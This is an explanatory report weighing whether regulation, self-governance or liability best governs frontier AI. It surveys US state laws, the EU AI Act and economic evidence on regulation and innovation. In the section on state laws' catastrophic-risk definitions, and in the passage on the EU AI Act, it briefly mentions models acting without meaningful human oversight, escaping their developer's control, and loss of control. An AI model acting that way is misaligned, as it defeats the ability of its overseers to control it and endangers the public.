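# Does regulation help or hinder frontier AI innovation, and can self-governance or liability replace it?

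## What do regulation, self-governance and liability mean for frontier AI, and what law exists now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building one takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Policymakers have argued for several years over how to make these companies careful. They disagree about whether binding rules slow the companies down, make no difference to them or help them, and about whether the companies' own safety commitments or the threat of lawsuits could replace statutes and regulators.

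Legislators needed a more precise definition than "most capable", so they defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that they probably cover only a handful of developers today, though cheaper computing may bring in more.

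All three state laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the company's decisions. Economists call such a loss an externality, and it leaves the company with too little reason to avoid it.

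### Rules, promises and lawsuits

Suppose a company finds, while testing an unreleased model, that the model could talk an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen.

Under ex ante regulation, a legislature or regulator tells a company in advance what it must do, such as test a model for a particular capability, report that capability, and perhaps hold the model back until a safeguard works. Officials can penalise the company for skipping a step even if nobody is harmed. This report uses "regulation" and "rules" in this sense throughout.

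Under self-governance, a company follows commitments it chose for itself. It usually sets these out in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. If no statute backs the framework, the company can rewrite it a week before release without legal penalty, though it may damage its reputation or lose staff.

Under liability, no official steps in before release. If someone later uses the model to start an outbreak, the victims can sue the company, and a court decides whether it must pay. Victims usually have to show negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which courts apply to narrower classes of cases, the company must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand.

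Liability is itself law, made by judges and legislatures and enforced by courts, so a proposal that liability should "replace law" means that it should replace rules set in advance. People injured by AI can already bring claims under ordinary tort law, and the new state statutes leave those claims alone. The duties in California's act add to whatever other law requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also preserves existing remedies, but it creates no private right to sue over a breach of the act itself. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for its main penalties, though the state's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

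Legislators also combine these approaches. California requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and can fine them for breaking those frameworks, which makes their promises legally binding. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code to show that they meet their legal obligations. Two California laws from September 2026 deal with independent verification, meaning testing or auditing by an outside body. They do not require developers to buy an audit, but an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Because the approaches are already combined, deciding whether self-governance or liability can replace regulation means working out what would be lost without the legal rules.

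### Four things people call innovation

The word "innovation" causes at least as much trouble, because people in this debate use it for four different things.

Speed at the frontier means how soon the leading companies produce a more capable model. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as resisting anything that could hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition, and he has this kind of speed in mind.

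In SB 53, California's legislature said that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies" behind it, and that greater transparency can advance competition. These aims concern the number of firms and have little to do with how fast OpenAI or Google releases its next model.

The best-known industry figure in the American debate is about adoption, or how quickly businesses and the public take up existing models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist attributes to faster adoption, and the total rests on the group's own assumptions.

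Finally, SB 53 also touches on the direction of research, meaning what developers and scientists choose to work on. It provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to foster research that benefits the public, but that part of the act operates only if the state budgets money for it.

A single rule can affect these four aspects of innovation differently. If a reporting duty costs every developer the same few million dollars, a company with revenue in the billions will hardly notice, while a start-up may give up. Progress at the frontier would then continue at the same pace, but with fewer developers behind it. The same duty might also make a hospital more willing to buy the product. So a claim that regulation "hurts innovation" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which of the four aspects it hurts.

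### The law in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have enacted rules aimed at frontier developers. The US Congress has not.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
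| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual filing from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and outside audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
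| United States, federal | No statute | None | None |

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, because of objections from the technology industry, then signed the more limited SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

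New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act's definitions close to California's, but the deadlines for reporting incidents still differ. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, so the act is already creating work for them although it is not yet in force.

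Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a statute on the same pattern, adding only a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial stake in the developer. Its duties take effect in stages, though some summaries give a single starting date, and the audits are more than a year away. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the three states hold roughly 20% of the American population and, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the country's AI market. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate there anyway. That seems right for the duties the three laws share, but developers still have to track each state's reporting deadlines and audit rules separately or meet the strictest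 everywhere.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training-data summaries, according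 to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed and that X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still meet the underlying legal duties, but it has given up one way of showing that it does. The reported delay to the AI Act applies to a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses of AI, which legislators pushed back to December 2027 and August 2028.

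The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. It has several competing federal bills and a voluntary accord, made in September 2026 between the White House and the heads of the leading companies. Much of the dispute is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Full preemption would override the three state acts, while "floor" preemption would set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in force.

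Politics has so far worked against federal preemption of state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws out of a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Such an order lacks the preemptive force of an act of Congress, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The November 2026 midterms then gave Democrats both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters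 said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Later that month one of the two sponsors of a leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, rewrote its preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal statute in 2027 would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

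### What each camp claims

Trade groups and the White House say that rules hinder innovation, above all when fifty states write different ones. But the CCIA's figure compares the cost of a single national rulebook with that of many state ones, so a person could accept the figure and still favour a strict national rulebook.

State politicians take the opposite view. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office predicted that it would "both boost innovation and protect public safety" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, said a month after it took effect that it was too soon to judge how well it worked.

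The claim that companies can police themselves, which Trump has encouraged, is about whether regulation is needed. So is the case for relying on liability, whose supporters argue that the threat of damages makes developers careful without officials having to know in advance what care requires. The California legislature, however, found that companies' voluntary frameworks did not all lead to reporting consistent enough to protect the public. Some groups want both liability and rules, including Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, which has called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

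Technology companies disagree about regulation. CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audits. Someone may believe that rules slow the leading developers and still support them because nothing else will make those developers careful enough. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that launched a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development, wants the slowdown itself, to give Congress time to write good law. It disagrees with the White House about whether fast frontier development is desirable.

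## How can regulation slow innovation, and what has been measured?

Regulation can slow innovation in several ways. Complying takes money and staff that a firm could have put into research. Waiting for an official's approval slows trial and error. A cost that is the same for every firm burdens small firms most, which protects large ones from competition. Investors can also move their money somewhere with lighter rules. Economists have looked for all of these effects outside AI, and much of the recent work concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

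The GDPR passed in 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. Each use of data needs a legal ground, such as consent, and a purpose stated in advance, and the organisation must keep records proving that it complied. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if no one was harmed.

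### Compliance work

Martin and von Grafenstein point out in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review, that a firm can pay for compliance without cutting its research budget by saving elsewhere. This doesn't work when the rules apply to the research itself, for instance when every new project needs its own risk assessment and legal agreements. The review cites a Scandinavian medical consortium that reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research over a three-year project.

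Surveys suggest that many firms feel regulation hinders their innovation. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asks companies each year whether the GDPR made innovation projects fail, or kept them from starting, in the previous 12 months. In 2019, 14% said yes. The figure has been at least 56% every year since 2020 and has reached 100%, which is hard to believe. A 2019 survey by the German research centre ZEW got less negative answers, with 35% of firms saying that the law had complicated innovation, under 5% that it had helped, and 40% that it had made no difference. Managers may blame the law for projects that failed for other reasons, and neither survey measures how much innovation was lost.

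Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, tried to measure the regulation's effect with German innovation survey data from 2011 to 2020. Almost every German firm has to comply with the GDPR, so they could not compare firms that were covered with firms that were not. Instead, they used managers' answers about whether data protection rules had affected their firm's innovation, for better or worse. They matched firms that said yes with similar firms that said no, and compared how the two groups' results changed after 2018.

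Total innovation output did not change significantly, but its make-up did. The share of sales from incremental products (new to the firm but already on the market) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical products (new to the market) fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms accounted for much of the shift.

Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced firms to reorganise their data, which showed them ways to improve existing products but used up resources they needed for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the "incremental innovations" were existing products altered to comply with the law, and that customers would not pay more for them. They note that even firms that called the GDPR an obstacle sold more incremental products. If they are right, firms got little in return for the radical products they gave up.

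The survey cannot settle this. It also covers only three years after the GDPR took effect, and a radical product can take longer than that to reach the market. Managers decided for themselves whether the law had affected them, so the comparison may include firms that blamed it for projects they lost for other reasons.

The GDPR may also have slowed AI research. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found that countries covered by the GDPR had lower rates of AI patenting after its announcement than countries outside it. National patent counts are an indirect measure, since they cannot show which inventors held back or why.

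### Waiting for approval

Suppose a team needs three months to improve a product and learns what to fix only once people use it. With no required review, it can release four versions a year. A nine-month review before each release cuts that to one, even if the review costs nothing. The wait also postpones the revenue that would have paid for the next version.

The best evidence on approval comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device types into classes and sometimes moves an established type from the strictest, Class III, to the more lightly regulated Class II. The types it doesn't move can serve as a comparison group.

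Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, linked FDA records to patents and health insurance claims. After the FDA eased its rules for a type of device, firms developed more and better technologies, more firms entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Smaller and less experienced firms increased their innovation most. In a 2022 draft, Rogers estimated that patenting rose 200% relative to the comparison groups, according to a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022). Because it comes from a draft, this figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

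Rogers also found that severe adverse events among patients did not increase, and that they declined for mature technologies and where the threat of lawsuits was greater. Rogers suggests that product standards and liability took the place of review before sale.

These results all concern established devices, whose risks the FDA had years to learn about before it relaxed the rules. In slides on the same research, Rogers calls the case for rules in advance "compelling" for high-risk, radical technologies. The results are good evidence that strict review can continue after it stops being useful, but they provide little evidence about reviewing a technology whose risks nobody yet understands.

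### Fixed costs and the advantage of incumbents

Blind and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which turnover fell at small firms exposed to the GDPR, and profit fell even more, while large firms had no such losses. Other researchers found that after the law took effect, websites cut back their dealings with outside suppliers of web technology and the market for that technology became more concentrated.

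Established firms also find it easier to get data. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that had to ask its long-standing customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with third parties. So the company could keep collecting data from its customers, while a newcomer with no customers would have struggled to get any.

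The most dramatic claim about small producers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The researchers expected the law to affect existing and new apps differently. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and will withdraw it if compliance would cost more, so the apps that disappear should mostly be ones that hardly anyone uses. A developer planning a new app has to guess what it will earn, so higher costs deter anyone who expects to earn too little to cover them, including some whose apps would have been hits.

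The data fitted this account. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they had accounted for only about 3% of usage. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers could predict success, they would mostly have dropped apps that were going to fail, and the number reaching 100,000 installations would have fallen much less.

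Janßen and colleagues found that 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the GDPR took effect, compared with between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. They took this as a sign that the law had reached well beyond Europe, and they could not find a part of the world it had not affected. But the numbers would be the same if the law had done very little and something else had removed apps everywhere.

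Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think Google's cleanup of its Play Store, rather than the GDPR, caused apps to disappear. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it began removing old ones. The number of apps on the Play Store fell by 116,654 in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the law. Janßen and colleagues had noted that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this difference could be due to either the GDPR or Google's cleanup.

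The evidence that the GDPR reduced new apps is stronger, because launches also fell on Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot explain the drop. But the fall began in 2017, almost a year before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the GDPR, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market may have been filling up. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. That is real harm from the law, but much less than a halving of new apps.

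Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by about 32%. They attribute the whole fall in new apps to the law and don't count any gains in privacy. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend.

### Rules that start at a certain size

Legislators often exempt small firms from the heavier duties by setting a size threshold, as California did for frontier developers, but this gives firms just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

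French firms that reach 50 employees must form a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) treated these duties as a tax on profit and estimated the rate at about 2.6%. The tax applies to all of a firm's profit once it reaches the threshold.

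Suppose a firm has 13 product lines that each earn €100, and a fourteenth would bring it to 50 employees. Without the rules, an innovation that added the fourteenth line would be worth €100. With them, it also triggers a 2.6% tax on all €1,400, or about €36, so it is worth only about €64. The same innovation would be worth the full €100 to a much smaller firm and about €97 to a much larger one, which already pays the tax.

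In the economists' model, the amount a firm innovates per product line is proportional to

(gain from one more innovation)^(1/(η − 1))

where η describes how steeply research costs rise as the firm tries to innovate more. They set η at 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. A large firm then innovates about 5% less per product line than a small one (0.974² ≈ 0.95), and the firm on the edge of the threshold about 60% less (0.64² ≈ 0.41).

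To test this, Aghion and colleagues matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly. Firms in Britain and the United States, where duties do not jump at 50 employees, do not seem to show the same slowdown.

Firms that stop at 49 employees may be unambitious for other reasons, so the economists also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. This is the strongest part of the study, because the growth in demand had nothing to do with the firms themselves. On average, a market 10% larger raised patenting by about 1.1%. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as we would expect if they were avoiding the threshold.

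The estimate for the whole economy depends more on the model. Aghion and colleagues put the loss of innovation at 5.4% in their working paper and at 5.7% in the text accepted by the *American Economic Review*. A loss of that size would cut France's annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Four-fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer new firms and a shift towards smaller ones. But when the economists allowed for uncertainty about the size of the implicit tax, a quarter of their simulations gave a loss of about 1% or less, and another quarter gave more than 10%.

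The lost innovation was nearly all incremental. When the economists looked only at the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the dip below 50 employees was barely visible. Their explanation is that a small improvement takes a firm just over the threshold, where it pays the full tax for a small gain. A breakthrough takes it far past the threshold, where the tax matters much less, so firms that do innovate have a reason to aim for breakthroughs.

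German firms under the GDPR shifted in the opposite direction, towards incremental products. This may be because the French rules penalise growth past a certain point, whatever the firm sells, while complying with the GDPR used up staff and money that firms needed to develop something new. If so, we need to know what triggers a new law's costs to predict which kind of innovation it will discourage.

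Aghion and colleagues also estimated that the French rules cost the country the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. That figure excludes any benefit to workers from safer workplaces or a say in how the firm is run, so it is not enough to judge whether the rules are worth having. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, particularly outside manufacturing, where firms patent much less of what they invent.

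### Investment that moves elsewhere

European start-ups depend heavily on American venture capital, and American investors can easily invest elsewhere. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a triple-difference design to compare industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the GDPR. This design removes the effects of a general slump in Europe, which would hit both kinds of European industry, and of a worldwide loss of interest in data businesses, which would hit both continents.

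In the European industries most exposed to the law, the number of financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone.

The triple-difference design is stronger than any available for the app stores, but a boom limited to data-heavy firms in America would produce the same result. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while Europe's stagnated. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this objection to a study of the GDPR and cloud computing, and it applies here too.

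The 19.2% also leaves out rounds that included both American and European investors, which became more common. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of European deals with both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. Investment by EU investors did not fall significantly, and the decline in American investment eased over time. Two of the researchers on the earlier version acknowledged outside support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

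These figures don't measure what the start-ups invented. An American fund that turns down a company in Berlin may back one in Boston instead, which would be a loss for Europe but perhaps not for innovation worldwide.

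## How can regulation speed innovation up, and what has been measured?

The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that partly or more than fully offsets the cost of complying. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that managers have limited attention and overlook profitable improvements, and that such rules push them to look. Economists who expect a rule to slow innovation usually assume that firms already make the best choices available to them, so a new rule can only take options away.

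### Rules that pay for themselves

Porter and van der Linde relied mainly on case studies. In one, the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker, faced closure for breaching its wastewater permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and only brought the company into compliance. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its plating water. The system saved more than $115,000 a year and paid for itself in about two years. The cleaner water also improved the plating.

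Such cases exist, but economists disagree about how common they are. Porter and van der Linde cited a survey of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 waste-reduction measures raised costs overall. But the plants had chosen those measures, and would mostly have avoided any that looked likely to lose money. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied with national totals, which Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises. The United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated savings were less than $2 billion.

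Porter and van der Linde are more convincing about forecasts. Industry groups tend to overestimate the cost of a proposed rule, partly because they oppose it and partly because they assume nobody will find a cheaper way to comply. In one study of the pulp and paper industry, companies had predicted a cost of $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. Innovation may have cut the cost, or the industry may have exaggerated it, but companies still had to pay to comply.

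The hypothesis applies only to well-designed rules. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it, to reward continued improvement, and to leave as little uncertainty as possible. They also preferred strict rules to lax ones, because a firm can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of a pipe, while a strict rule may force it to redesign its process, and the savings come from the redesign.

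Economists have since split the hypothesis into weak and strong versions. The weak version is that regulation prompts some innovation. The strong version is that this innovation more than pays for compliance, so regulated firms end up more productive. Many also test a narrow version, that flexible rules prompt more innovation than prescriptive ones.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation increases innovation, has the most empirical support. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that they confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the narrow and strong versions much more often. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and also found that environmental regulation increased green innovation, but it found support for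 the narrow version too.

On the strong version of Porter's hypothesis, Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb think this fits the strong version, with gains building up across an economy over time. The pattern could also arise because countries with growing economies can afford stricter rules. The usual null result is a problem for both the claim that environmental rules ruin competitiveness and Porter's claim that they improve it.

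Even the weak version is less impressive than it sounds, because a firm that has to cut its emissions will naturally invent ways to do so. A count of its green patents does not show whether its engineers would otherwise have invented something else.

### What firms choose to invent

In the theory of directed technical change, firms do research where they expect it to be profitable. A rule that changes which research is profitable will therefore change what they invent, even if they spend no more on research.

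Suppose a company can afford one of two research projects, each costing €1 million. One would cut its labour costs by €1.2 million, and the other would cut its carbon emissions by 20,000 tonnes. If emitting carbon is free, the second project earns the company nothing. If the company has to pay €70 for each tonne, the second project saves it €1.4 million, so it switches. It does the same amount of research, but on a cleaner technology.

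The EU has run such a system, the Emissions Trading System, since 2005. It requires power stations and factories above a certain size to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and companies can buy and sell the permits. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares regulated companies with similar unregulated ones, which is possible because the criteria for inclusion apply to individual plants. The system raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10%. Their patenting in other technologies did not fall, so they seem to have added clean research without cutting other research, which is a better result than the theory predicts.

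Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the system raised Europe's total low-carbon patents by only about 1%, because companies inside it filed few of them and companies outside it showed no change. In LSE's *Has the EU ETS induced low-carbon innovation?*, they concluded that the system, in its form at the time, might not be driving Europe's surge in low-carbon technology. A more recent and more favourable study by CIRCLE (2026), a research centre at Lund University, found that regions more exposed to strict carbon pricing had more environmental innovation, particularly over longer periods, and that some of it spread to neighbouring regions and trading partners.

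The form of the rule probably matters as much as its strictness. A company that pays for every tonne it emits gains from each further cut, but a company that has met a fixed limit gains nothing by cutting further. Public Policy Bulletin (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in market-based policies such as carbon taxes increased firms' clean patents by 32.9%, while prescriptive limits had no significant effect. The increase amounts to about 0.05 of a patent, which looks large as a percentage partly because the average firm files so few clean patents.

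Carbon pricing also had two advantages that other rules may lack. Regulators could measure the harm in tonnes, and companies had cleaner technologies to switch to. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) argues that carbon prices worked because renewable energy and electrification were already emerging as alternatives. Without them, the price would have acted mostly as a tax.

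### Standards and trust

Some products are worth little until other people invest too. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars until there are charging stations, which companies hesitate to build until there are electric cars to use them. Firms can also hold back because they do not know which of several incompatible technologies will win. A regulator who picks a common standard lets everyone invest at once.

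The usual example of regulation speeding up innovation is GSM, the European mobile phone standard. The EU mandated it while several standards competed in the United States, and Nokia and Ericsson went on to lead the world in network equipment during the 1990s. Meyers and de Streel attribute their success to the mandate, which let the two companies sell the same equipment across the continent. But this is only one case, and Nokia and Ericsson had helped to develop GSM, so the EU was requiring a technology they already knew well. A regulator who moves too early can also lock an industry into a worse technology. Critics said this of the EU's USB-C charger requirement, although no clearly better connector seems to have appeared elsewhere.

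Regulation can also widen a market by building trust. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, they will not pay extra for safety, and careful producers cannot recover what they spent on it. A minimum standard or a credible label solves this. In 1977, Germany introduced its Blue Angel label for products that meet strict environmental criteria. According to Porter and van der Linde, oil and gas heaters became much more efficient after the label was extended to them, and their emissions of several pollutants fell by more than 30%. Producers chose whether to apply for the label, so this supports government certification more than compulsory rules.

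The evidence for digital products is thinner. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) mentions studies that link some privacy laws to small gains in consumer trust. The EU expected the GDPR to create a European industry in privacy-enhancing technology. Demand did grow, but Meyers and de Streel say that American companies now lead because they can raise risk capital more easily and lay off staff at less cost when a project fails.

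Meyers and de Streel accept that regulation can force a market open, as when governments stopped telephone monopolies from deciding which modems customers could plug in. But they doubt that digital rules have generally helped innovation in Europe. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the centre, supported the project.

### Waiting for the rule

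A firm can adapt to a strict rule or profit from a lenient one, but it has trouble planning for a rule that hasn't been written. Suppose a project costs 100 and will return 150 if a forthcoming rule is lenient or 60 if it is strict, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. Investing now returns 105 on average, a gain of 5.

The firm could instead wait a year and invest only if the rule turns out to be lenient. Half the time it would gain 50 and half the time it would lose nothing, so it would gain 25 on average. Discounting that by 10% for the year's delay makes it worth about 23 today. So the firm waits, even though starting now would also be profitable on average.

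Now suppose the legislature settles on a moderate rule, and the project will pay 105 for certain. The average payoff hasn't changed, but the firm has nothing to learn by waiting. It would earn the same 5 a year later, worth about 4.5 today, so it invests at once. If the legislature had settled on the strict rule, the firm would know the project pays only 60 and would never invest. Certainty therefore speeds up only the projects that are worth doing under the rule.

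The example assumes that the firm cannot recover the 100 once it has spent it, and that no rival takes the market during the year. Even if a rival might, the firm in this example should still wait unless it thinks the chance of losing the market is above about 78%.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen judge the evidence that uncertainty holds back innovation to be stronger than the evidence that regulation does. In one study they cite, the first medical device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones. Some of that extra time must come from the device's novelty, but the delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance, which suggests that unclear requirements were also a cause. Other studies link uncertain regulation to less research spending and patenting.

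It is hard to separate the burden of a rule from the effect of uncertainty about it. With nearly every new law, firms don't know at first how officials will apply it, so a study of the first few years measures both effects together. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that the German firms that moved towards incremental products after the GDPR may have done so partly because they were unsure how to comply.

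Governments also create uncertainty by loosening rules, or by threatening to. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think Trump's executive order against state AI laws may have done this, since developers cannot tell which laws will survive. Porter and van der Linde proposed that regulators promise to keep a standard in place for a fixed period, such as five years. Long notice before a rule starts also has a drawback, because companies may use the time to lobby. Meyers and de Streel give the example of European carmakers, who had years to prepare for the EU's ban on combustion engines and put much of their effort into resisting it.

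### Three European laws and 4.7 million patent applications

If these benefits are large, they should be visible in places that regulate heavily, but many people see Europe as evidence of the opposite. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi named regulatory burden as one of the main causes of Europe's weak competitiveness.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) tested that view with 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. It compared the average number of patent filings before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal (the climate programme that the EU announced in December 2019) and the AI Act, in the technology that each one affects.

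| Package and technology | Years compared | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| Green Deal: batteries | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +55.2% | +40.1% | +124.9% |
| AI Act: machine learning and related methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

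European filings rose in all four comparisons, and rose faster than American ones in three. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the packages reduced innovation in absolute terms and that regulation combined with industrial policy encouraged it.

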